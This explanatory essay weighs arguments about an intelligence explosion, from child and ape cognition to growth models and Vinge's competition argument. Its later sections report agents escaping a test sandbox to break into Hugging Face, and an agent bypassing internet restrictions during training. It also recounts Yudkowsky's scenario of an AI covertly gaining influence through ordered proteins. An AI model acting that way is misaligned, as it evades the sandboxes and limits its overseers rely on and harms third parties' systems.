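### Children, apes, monkeys and ravens

Researchers can compare human and ape minds before culture has taught the humans much by testing young children. If humans differ from apes mainly in general reasoning, young children should already do better than apes on every kind of problem, whereas if humans are specialised for learning from one another, children should do better mainly on social problems.

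In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues compared children, chimpanzees and orang-utans on sixteen tasks, some about the physical world and some about other individuals. Their sample of great apes was the largest anyone had tested, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, a review of such tests. The children were two and a half years old, and the chimpanzees were ten on average. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the children and chimpanzees performed very similarly on the physical tasks, but the children did better than both chimpanzees and orang-utans on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

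This is some evidence for the cultural reading, but a two-and-a-half-year-old human has most of her mental development ahead of her, while a ten-year-old chimpanzee is nearly adult. Equal scores at those ages could therefore hide a large difference in what their brains can eventually do. Testing older children would not solve the problem, because they have had years of teaching. The testers were also human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children.

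The tests may also fail to measure the abilities that larger brains provide. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons given the same tasks had results largely comparable to those of the apes. Ravens also did about as well as apes, although a raven's brain weighs only a few per cent as much as a chimpanzee's. If the tests barely distinguish ravens from apes, equal scores for children and chimpanzees are weak evidence that the two reason equally well about objects.

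Chimpanzees also have some social understanding. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that when someone has a false belief about where an object is, chimpanzees look in advance towards the place where that person will search. The social difference between apes and children is therefore one of degree, though small differences in how well a species learns from others could add up over thousands of generations.

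### Chollet's brain in a jar

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later designed the ARC tests, used the cultural reading to argue against an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky quoted his 2017 essay at length and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet's argument has roughly these steps:

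1. No intelligence is fully general. Each is specialised for a body, an environment and a set of problems.
2. A human brain develops human intelligence only among other humans. Children who grow up in the wild never fully learn to speak.
3. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science.
4. The environment, not the brain, now limits what an intelligent person can do.
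5. A better brain would therefore not bring a proportional gain in power, just as a faster conveyor belt does not speed up the rest of a factory.

To support the first step, Chollet asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant, because the real world has patterns that most possible problems lack.

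He illustrated this with a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that the next toss will be heads as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

A rule that estimates a coin's chance of heads from past tosses might give one half before any tosses, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule would be useless in a universe where the past had no bearing on the future. In ours it can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 per cent. A person is more general still, because she would also notice if heads and tails alternated. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and humans, unlike octopuses, have enough of it to work on the Moon.

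Yudkowsky explained the case of children raised in the wild by arguing that brains evolve to rely on whatever is always present. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without light, but the light doesn't contain the ability to see. Human children have always grown up among people, so there was no selection for a mind that could develop without them. This is a good reply to the second step, but it doesn't answer the manioc example, because even a person with a fully developed mind could not easily have discovered how to make the root safe.

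To support the fourth step, Chollet pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable. He also thought that a gifted person 10,000 years ago, who could not read and knew fewer than 5,000 words, would have had few chances to use that gift. Yudkowsky replied that humans differ too little from one another to show what a much better brain could do, since Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. He added that the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets either, and that it would have been wrong to infer from this that humans never would.

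Chollet wrote that an individual human is "pretty much useless on its own". Crivello quotes this line in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* and objects that individuals drive progress. Both can be right, because everyone depends on what others have learned, but only a few of the people with access to the same libraries add much to them. Since those people share a culture, differences between individuals must explain some of the difference in what they achieve. These probably include intelligence, along with effort, money and luck.

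### Why groups of chimpanzees do not build cities

Chimpanzees live in groups and learn some techniques from one another, but they have not accumulated enough knowledge to build even a village. The obvious explanation is that cumulative culture needs a certain kind of brain. Yudkowsky imagined giving chimpanzees a device that transferred skills directly between brains, and thought they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But humans also need culture to build things such as kayaks.

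If brains and culture were both necessary, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a rectangle's length or width contributed more to its area. We can still ask what would happen if either brains or culture improved again. That question is more useful for understanding the Singularity, because an AI would arrive in a world that already has culture.

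Yudkowsky considered the possibility that the great gain in power happened only once. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge and think abstractly, and no similar threshold remains. A brain as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's would then bring a much smaller increase in power, because culture would not begin a second time. The third premise of the argument would fail even though the human brain was essential to the rise of humans.

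He thought it unlikely that such a young species had already crossed every important threshold. Human communication is slow and loses a lot of information, and people cannot expand or rewrite their brains. He also asked why the printing press seems to have brought such large gains if the decisive step was complete once people could speak. But printing improved culture without changing brains, so the example shows that further gains from sharing knowledge were possible, not that a better brain would bring any.

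The rise of humans is evidence that a change that looks modest to an anatomist can have enormous consequences, and nothing known about the human brain suggests that it is the best possible. But this rise happened only once, and no species has had one of the two causes, better brains and shared culture, without the other. So we cannot infer from it whether the next improvement in brains would matter as much, or how quickly. In *what is man that thou art mindful*, DeLong calls humanity an "anthology intelligence", in which knowledge accumulates across people and generations. But he warns that accounts of how we became so powerful easily turn into just-so stories that support a position on a present-day issue.

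### An AI that inherits the library

Early humans built their culture almost from nothing, but an AI trained on human writing starts with much of that culture. It doesn't need to discover algebra or how to prepare manioc, because people have written about both. What we expect to happen next depends on whether we think humans became powerful through better brains or through shared culture.

If better brains were the main cause, this inheritance should let a greater mind have its effect much faster. Humans had to accumulate knowledge for hundreds of thousands of years before their intelligence made them powerful. A greater-than-human AI could immediately apply a better mind to everything that people have written down, and might soon see in old experiments what the original researchers had missed.

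If shared culture was the main cause, most of what an AI would inherit is knowledge people already have. An AI that has read far more than any person can combine ideas from fields that no single expert knows, which could be very valuable. To go further, it would have to add new knowledge, often only as fast as events in the outside world allow. Badly prepared manioc, for example, causes illness years later, and an AI could not have read about this before anyone knew it. Texts also leave out much of what a surgeon or boatbuilder knows. Chollet therefore expected AIs to contribute to civilisation as people do, and civilisation to use them to build better AIs.

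But an AI does not always need human culture. The first AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than any human. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general AI could not outdo human methods of reasoning and science in the same way.

AlphaGo Zero replaced the human tradition with practice, playing about 4.9 million games in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero could practice this much because a computer can play Go very quickly and determine with certainty who won. A computer can also check a mathematical proof or run a program, so AI may need human culture least in mathematics and programming. It may need human culture more for developing medicines or constitutions,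 which nobody can test millions of times in a few days.

AIs could also become powerful through shared culture, by sharing knowledge better than people do, so the cultural explanation doesn't necessarily make a sudden change less likely. Yudkowsky imagined thousands of Einsteins who could copy themselves and transfer complete skills to one another. He also gave the opposing argument, that going from sharing nothing to sharing a little may matter more than all later improvements.

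A simple model shows how much depends on the details. Suppose that a population adds an amount d of knowledge in each generation and keeps a fraction r of what it had before. Its stock of knowledge eventually settles at

d / (1 − r)

If r is 0.9, the stock is 10d, and if r is 0.99, it is 100d. In this model, the last improvements in retention bring the largest gains, which contradicts an assumption behind the argument about the first step. Books already preserve much of what people write down, so the gain from AI would come mainly from skills, such as surgery, that each generation has to relearn but software could copy.

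AIs that became powerful through shared culture would resemble early humans more than a single brilliant machine would. Each AI might be no more intelligent than a person, just as each builder of the first cities was probably no more intelligent than the hunters of 50,000 years before. Under Vinge's definition, their rise would be the Singularity only if the group itself qualified as a greater-than-human intelligence.

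## Would a greater mind set the pace of change, or would society?

Vinge expected the first greater-than-human mind to transform the world within "a month or two (or a day or two)". He thought its arrival might surprise even the researchers responsible, who might only have adjusted some parameters in a program that had never worked before. In the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged in September 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after an AI gained transhuman scientific abilities. Max More thought that institutions would slow any such mind down, and that people should expect a "Surge" rather than a Singularity.

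### More's Surge

More had no doubt that AI would eventually reach human level, but he questioned what Vinge expected to happen next. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. An AI that merely thought faster might do no better, because a community of human researchers can do just as much work by dividing it up. He thought that without better ideas about what intelligence is, enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

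Even if a much greater mind appeared suddenly, More expected its effects to be gradual. It would need money and the cooperation of people, firms and other machines, and it would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would mostly have to work at the speed of the organisations it depended on. Suppose an AI takes an afternoon to work out a cheaper way to make steel. A steelmaker must first believe the method works, then borrow money, build a new plant, train staff and find customers who trust the new steel in a bridge.

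More cited computers as evidence. Businesses had used them for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared, which he attributed to the time firms took to reorganise their work. He thought the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He expected a few to make little difference to the world economy and a great many to speed it up considerably.

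More thought physical change would take time, with one important exception. If advanced nanotechnology and robotics already existed when the superintelligence arrived, it could have things built without waiting for a construction firm. His argument therefore depends partly on the order in which technologies arrive, and it weakens as factories become automated.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction novelist who also commented in 1998, made a similar point in the language of physics. Any singularity in an equation disappears, he wrote, if one adds a simple "resistive term". For example, the equation dx/dt = kx² sends x to infinity in a finite time. In the equation

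dx/dt = kx² − cx³

x also rises steeply from a small starting value, but it levels off at k/c. Benford expected the resistance to come from breakdowns, power failures and the anger of people left behind. Those who passed through the Singularity would still have to deal with the rest of humanity to get anything physical done.

Vinge replied that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. If so, society could set the pace only while the greater minds needed its power stations and factories. More and Benford did not say how long that would be, and Vinge did not say how the new infrastructure would be built so quickly.

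### Does more intelligence mean faster growth?

More remarked that an overnight transformation seems more natural to a computer scientist than to an economist. Hanson, the economist among the commentators, largely agreed, and argued that a gain in intelligence would not necessarily make an economy grow faster.

Suppose an economy grows by 3 per cent a year, and a new kind of mind makes design work so cheap that output jumps by 20 per cent. The jump equals about six years of ordinary growth. If nothing else changes, the economy then keeps growing at 3 per cent from its new level. Hanson thought that quicker or cleverer calculation would normally bring a one-time gain of this kind. He accepted that growth may speed up as the world economy gets larger, so a jump in output could raise the growth rate a little. But that effect had been at work for millennia and gave no reason to expect anything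 beyond the historical trend.

Yudkowsky later answered that all gains are one-time in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. Economies grow because new gains keep following old ones, and he saw no reason for them to stop at any particular point. This is a good reason to expect growth to continue, but growth will accelerate only if each gain also helps the greater mind find the next one sooner.

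Hanson described how people often imagine this happening. An engineer redesigns herself to be 1 per cent smarter, and then does it again. If the task never gets harder, each round takes her slightly less time than the last. If the first round takes a month, the total for all the rounds is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months

so her intelligence would become infinite in less than eight and a half years.

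He thought the task gets harder over time because people make the easiest improvements first, and that it was a mistake to assume otherwise. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so further years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made chip engineers much more capable, yet Moore's Law did not speed up, because chips became harder to design.

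An equation helps to locate the disagreement. Let I be the engineer's intelligence, and suppose that the work needed for each further 1 per cent grows in proportion to I^d. She works at a rate proportional to I, so

dI/dt = kI^p, where p = 2 − d

In the naive version the task never gets harder, so d is 0 and p is 2. If the difficulty rises exactly as fast as her ability, d is 1 and p is 1, and her growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises faster, p is below 1, and her intelligence still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Her intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time only if p is greater than 1, as in the growth models Sandberg reviewed. Every case in the table starts from I = 1 and growth of 3 per cent a year.

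| Value of p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 years | 39 years | 55 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years | Growth stays exponential |
| 2 | 17 years | 8 years | 4 years | I reaches infinity after 33 years |

After five years, *I* has risen by about 16 per cent in the first two cases and by 18 per cent in the third. An observer with slightly unreliable measurements could not tell which of the three cases they were in.

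Hanson's example of the chip engineers suggests that p is near 1. Yudkowsky thought such history was a poor guide, because it covers only people whose tools improved while their brains stayed the same. People couldn't use the gains from farming, science or computers to get larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could use its gains to get more hardware and better algorithms for itself. A higher p is therefore possible but not established, since improvements to itself may also get harder for the AI to find.

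### Smarter minds, or more of them?

Economists have since applied this kind of equation to AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when progress in AI would keep accelerating by itself, even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stopped growing. They focused on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training an AI to a given standard takes less computing power.

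The answer depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage increase in how fast researchers discover better algorithms when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. It plays the same role as p. Growth fades if the elasticity is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and accelerates without outside help if it is above 1.

The total combines two effects. First, existing algorithms can make new ones easier or harder to find. Economists have found that this effect alone falls well short of 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Second, better algorithms make AI more capable, which can help it find still better ones. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relied on the second effect. Cunningham and colleagues showed that this effect is not sufficient, because even a laboratory run entirely by AI could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

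Their model combines the quantity and quality of AI researchers in a single number:

N = K × C^γ

K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C is how capable each of them is, and γ (gamma) determines how much capability is worth compared with quantity. A laboratory can use K to run more copies or to run the same copies faster. C is calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI's results on many tests, and C rises by a factor of about 2.7 with each point. Existing estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra point has the same effect as 16 to 35 per cent more computing power for running AI researchers.

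If a laboratory's progress speeds up, the growth figures alone can't show why. The laboratory might have twice as many AI researchers as before, the same number running twice as fast, or the same number with better ideas. Vinge's definition requires a greater-than-human mind, so a steep growth curve doesn't prove that the Singularity has occurred, and someone would have to examine the minds themselves to find out.

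The formula also assumes that a laboratory can always make up for lower quality with higher quantity. Vinge's dog is a counterexample if no number of dogs, however fast, could prove a theorem. The assumption is reasonable when comparing AIs that differ by a few index points, but it may fail for the case that mattered most to Vinge, strong superhumanity, in which a mind is better in kind.

Science offers some evidence about whether adding more minds speeds up change. Yudkowsky thought the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite having vastly more scientists in the later period, though he admitted he knew most fields only from a distance. One explanation is that problems got harder about as fast as the number of scientists grew. Another is that each discovery depends on earlier ones, so extra scientists have to wait. Either would also hold back a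 large population of AIs. Yudkowsky thought faults in how people organise science mattered more, and a single AI spreading onto more hardware might not share those faults.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is today. The result is easiest to follow through one year of progress:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has been rising about threefold a year, while the effort going into research has also roughly tripled each year.
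2. A threefold rise in efficiency adds about 7 points to the capabilities index.
3. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, those 7 points would have to triple the productivity of research. That requires about 15 per cent for each point.
4. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent a point, which makes research a little less than twice as productive.

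On these figures, AI already speeds up its own development, but progress would slow if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because it relies on self-reports from companies and engineers. The return has also been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues did not rule out that it would soon pass the threshold.

### Thinking time and waiting time

Amdahl's law limits what a faster mind can do for a project, just as it limits what more staff can do for a company. If a fraction f of the work goes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

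1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in just over three days. The project still takes a year and three days, which is slightly less than ten times as fast. Making the AI a million times faster would save only about three more days.

Researchers in some fields spend much more time waiting for equipment than those in others. Theoretical mathematics depends almost entirely on thought, while high-energy physicists need particle accelerators that take years to build. Yudkowsky suspected that doubling the speed of every astronomer would only make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He reasoned that if a laboratory shuts at night so that its researchers can sleep, its progress must be limited mainly by their thinking, because otherwise someone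 would keep the equipment running. Most laboratories do shut at night. If this is right, faster minds would help in most fields, at least until the equipment became the slowest part.

AI research also involves waiting. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. An AI with an excellent idea for a new model must still run the model to find out whether the idea works. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even the most intelligent AI could only double that use. AI research might therefore speed up for a while, then slow down as AI ran out of the improvements it was good at finding.

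#### Ways around the slow steps

A greater mind could try to shorten the waiting time. In the ten-year project, once the AI has reduced the thinking to three days, cutting the experiments from a year to a month would make the whole project about 11 times faster again, so a sensible mind would turn to the experiments next. Yudkowsky argued that nobody has yet had a strong reason to build very fast laboratory equipment, because it would have sat idle while slow human researchers were thinking.

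He also thought that a greater mind could learn much more from data that people had already collected. He imagined it as an entire civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, searching every scrap of information for the quickest way to gain more influence over the world, rather than as a fast mind waiting helplessly for its first observation. The AI might send genetic sequences to companies that make proteins to order, some of which delivered within three days, and use the proteins to build molecular factories. The change would be sudden for everyone else, even if those few days felt like thousands of years to the AI.

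One step in this story has since been partly tested. In 2013 nobody could reliably predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and Yudkowsky thought that if pure thought could solve that problem, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes with about the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Biologists have found it extremely useful, but six years later nobody has molecular factories. AlphaFold is a specialised program, not the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's story, so this does not refute him, but it suggests that solving one hard problem may leave many other slow steps in place.

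Some steps would also stay slow however intelligent the AI was. An AI might correctly predict the result of a long drug trial on the first day, but regulators would be unwise to trust it until its earlier predictions had come true, and they would have to wait the usual time for those results.

#### How delay sets the pace

A self-sustaining process can still grow slowly. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself. But about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Because the reaction needed these late neutrons to grow, it took two minutes to double, which gave the team plenty of time to control it. With the same multiplication and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thought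 that the time needed to build new sensors and machines might slow an intelligence explosion in the same way.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds this delay into its model. The thing that improves in the model is the whole research system, including the processes for testing, training and deploying each new AI. The outcome depends on how much a better AI helps research, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long each improvement takes to help produce the next.

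The pace of change depends heavily on how long each round of AI improvement takes. If every round makes research 50 per cent more productive, productivity doubles about every three and a half years when a round takes two years, and in a little over seven weeks when a round takes a month. The AI is equally good at improving AI in both cases. Much of the difference in time depends on how long people spend on testing, getting approval and installing new chips.

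Money also affects the pace. Higher revenue from AI pays for more chips, which help produce better AI, so a company's sales can sustain a feedback loop even when its algorithms alone would not. But as Cunningham and colleagues note, most of what AI laboratories spend comes from outside investors who expect later profits. If those investors lost confidence, progress would slow, however good the latest model was.

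### What has reached the economy so far

Software is a good place to look for these effects because AI writes it so well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

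Amdahl's law gives one way to interpret the gap. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and the whole process 1.3 times as fast, then coding took up about 36 per cent of the time needed to release a program. The rest might go on deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. Even instant coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times as frequent. This is a rough illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the study's highest figure, a 180 per cent increase, and more activity does not always mean more useful code. The downloads suggest that users' limited time to try new software is another constraint, one outside the programmers' control.

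The wider economy has changed even less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. These results are what More would have predicted, although executives may fail to notice small gains, and AI improved greatly during the period they were asked about.

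The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) made the fullest recent case for his view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, which includes changing how people and organisations work. In their view, adoption takes decades, however fast invention is. They gave the example of electricity, where factory owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole factories to take advantage of electric motors.

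Unlike an electric motor, however, a greater mind could redesign a factory. It might produce a detailed plan for each firm, and training for all its staff, in an afternoon. That would shorten one part of the delay, but staff would still have to learn new jobs, owners would have to write off working machinery, and someone would have to be responsible if the new process hurt people.

Adoption does not always take decades. In his 1998 commentary, Sandberg gave the example of the mobile phone, which Swedes nicknamed the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost only rich people had one. Within about ten years it was an ordinary possession. He thought that new technologies were spreading faster and faster. The phone spread quickly partly because buyers could use it without reorganising anything. The same is true of a chatbot, whereas an AI that runs a hospital's operating theatres would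 require reorganisation, as electrifying factories did.

Sandberg also considered what happens when invention outruns adoption. Groups that get each new technology early can use it to get the next one even earlier, so they may move further and further ahead of everyone else. If that happened, no single pace of change would describe the whole society. People in a few laboratories might experience something like Vinge's Singularity while most others noticed little change.

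Cunningham and colleagues call one version of this a narrow acceleration. AI might rapidly become better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but improve much more slowly at most of the work that people pay for. Progress inside the laboratories could then accelerate without the economy speeding up to a similar degree. They note that some of this progress could eventually spread to other kinds of work, but their model does not show whether or when it would.

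In his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that if the Singularity were really developing, the most effective research organisations would no longer suffer from crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show staff at the leading AI laboratories growing two- or threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At least until 2025, the organisations with the best access to AI still wanted many more people.

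### Vinge's argument from competition

Institutions might also stop a greater mind from appearing at all. Vinge thought this impossible, and argued roughly as follows:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic.
2. The advantage is so great that a law or custom against such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first.
3. Progress would therefore continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".
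4. So if the Singularity can happen, it will.

He applied the same reasoning to safety. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

This argument is about society because it depends on how rivals behave while trying to build a greater mind, not on what that mind is like. It would apply equally well to a new weapon. Vinge's Singularity may be a cognitive event, but he says human rivalry makes it inevitable.

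His conclusion depends on what the rivals want. If each laboratory would rather build the machine first, whatever the others do, then only an outside authority can stop them. But a machine that its makers cannot control may not benefit them. A laboratory that believes this might prefer to wait if the others wait too. It would still race if it expected them to race, so the outcome would depend on whether the laboratories could check on one another. Vinge assumed that each laboratory would race whatever the others did, and he did not discuss the case where they would prefer to wait together.

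Vinge did see the appeal of arguments like his own. When Yudkowsky claimed that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge was tempted to agree, but noted that many of the most successful ideologies had claimed both goodness and inevitability, whether or not the claims were true.

#### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their AI training, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of Vinge's argument. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated for a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account,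 *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had trouble with its own models during security tests, and wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

A longer stop followed an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks.

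Companies can therefore pause, even amid intense competition, when they think their own systems are getting out of control. But Vinge's claim was about what their rivals would do. On 22 September, two days after the incident at OpenAI, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. On 30 September Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first. OpenAI had itself begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. The pauses delayed particular projects by weeks, but the industry as a whole kept advancing.

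A change in Anthropic's policy fits Vinge's reasoning even better. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor. It no longer considered itself bound to pause if doing so would only let a rival overtake it.

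#### Calls to slow down together

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic tried to address the problem of rivals. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another competitor, wrote "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

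A company can accept outside evaluators without falling behind, so this commitment is not strong evidence that the laboratories would give up an advantage. Evaluators might still make a later agreement possible. If each laboratory would wait as long as the others did, it most needs someone it trusts to report whether they are waiting. However, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat (2026) in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

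Governments could solve the problem of rivals, at least within their borders, by binding all of them at once. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. President Trump instead vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court can enforce it. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. None of these measures requires anyone to stop building more capable AI.

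This partly supports Vinge, but he predicted that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the result. In 2026 the American government was closer to fearing that it would lose the race, so that prediction remains untested.

#### How much time could a stop buy?

Governments that did want to stop would have an advantage that was not obvious in 1993. Training the most capable AI now takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which few companies can afford and which are hard to hide. An agreement among a few companies and countries might be enough for a while.

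The advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. If efficiency kept rising threefold a year, a model that takes 1,000 large data centres' worth of computing power today would need only about four after five years. More and more groups would be able to build it, and a ban would have to cover all of them. Efficiency might rise more slowly if the largest laboratories stopped, since they do much of the research. But a pause of a few years still looks much more feasible than a permanent ban, so Vinge's argument is stronger against a ban than against a pause.

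*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in only a few years. People would then face a rapid succession of decisions that are hard to reverse, such as those about new weapons and dictatorships that rely on AI. If a century of progress took five years, a parliament that spent two years on a law would see forty years' worth of change before it voted. Institutions that had prepared the law beforehand would not need to decide so quickly.

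Vinge left room for this kind of choice. He thought the Singularity was inevitable, but he wrote that "we are the initiators" and compared it to an avalanche, which a small movement can start. He thought people could choose the starting conditions and so make some outcomes more likely than others, though he admitted that it might not be clear which way to push.
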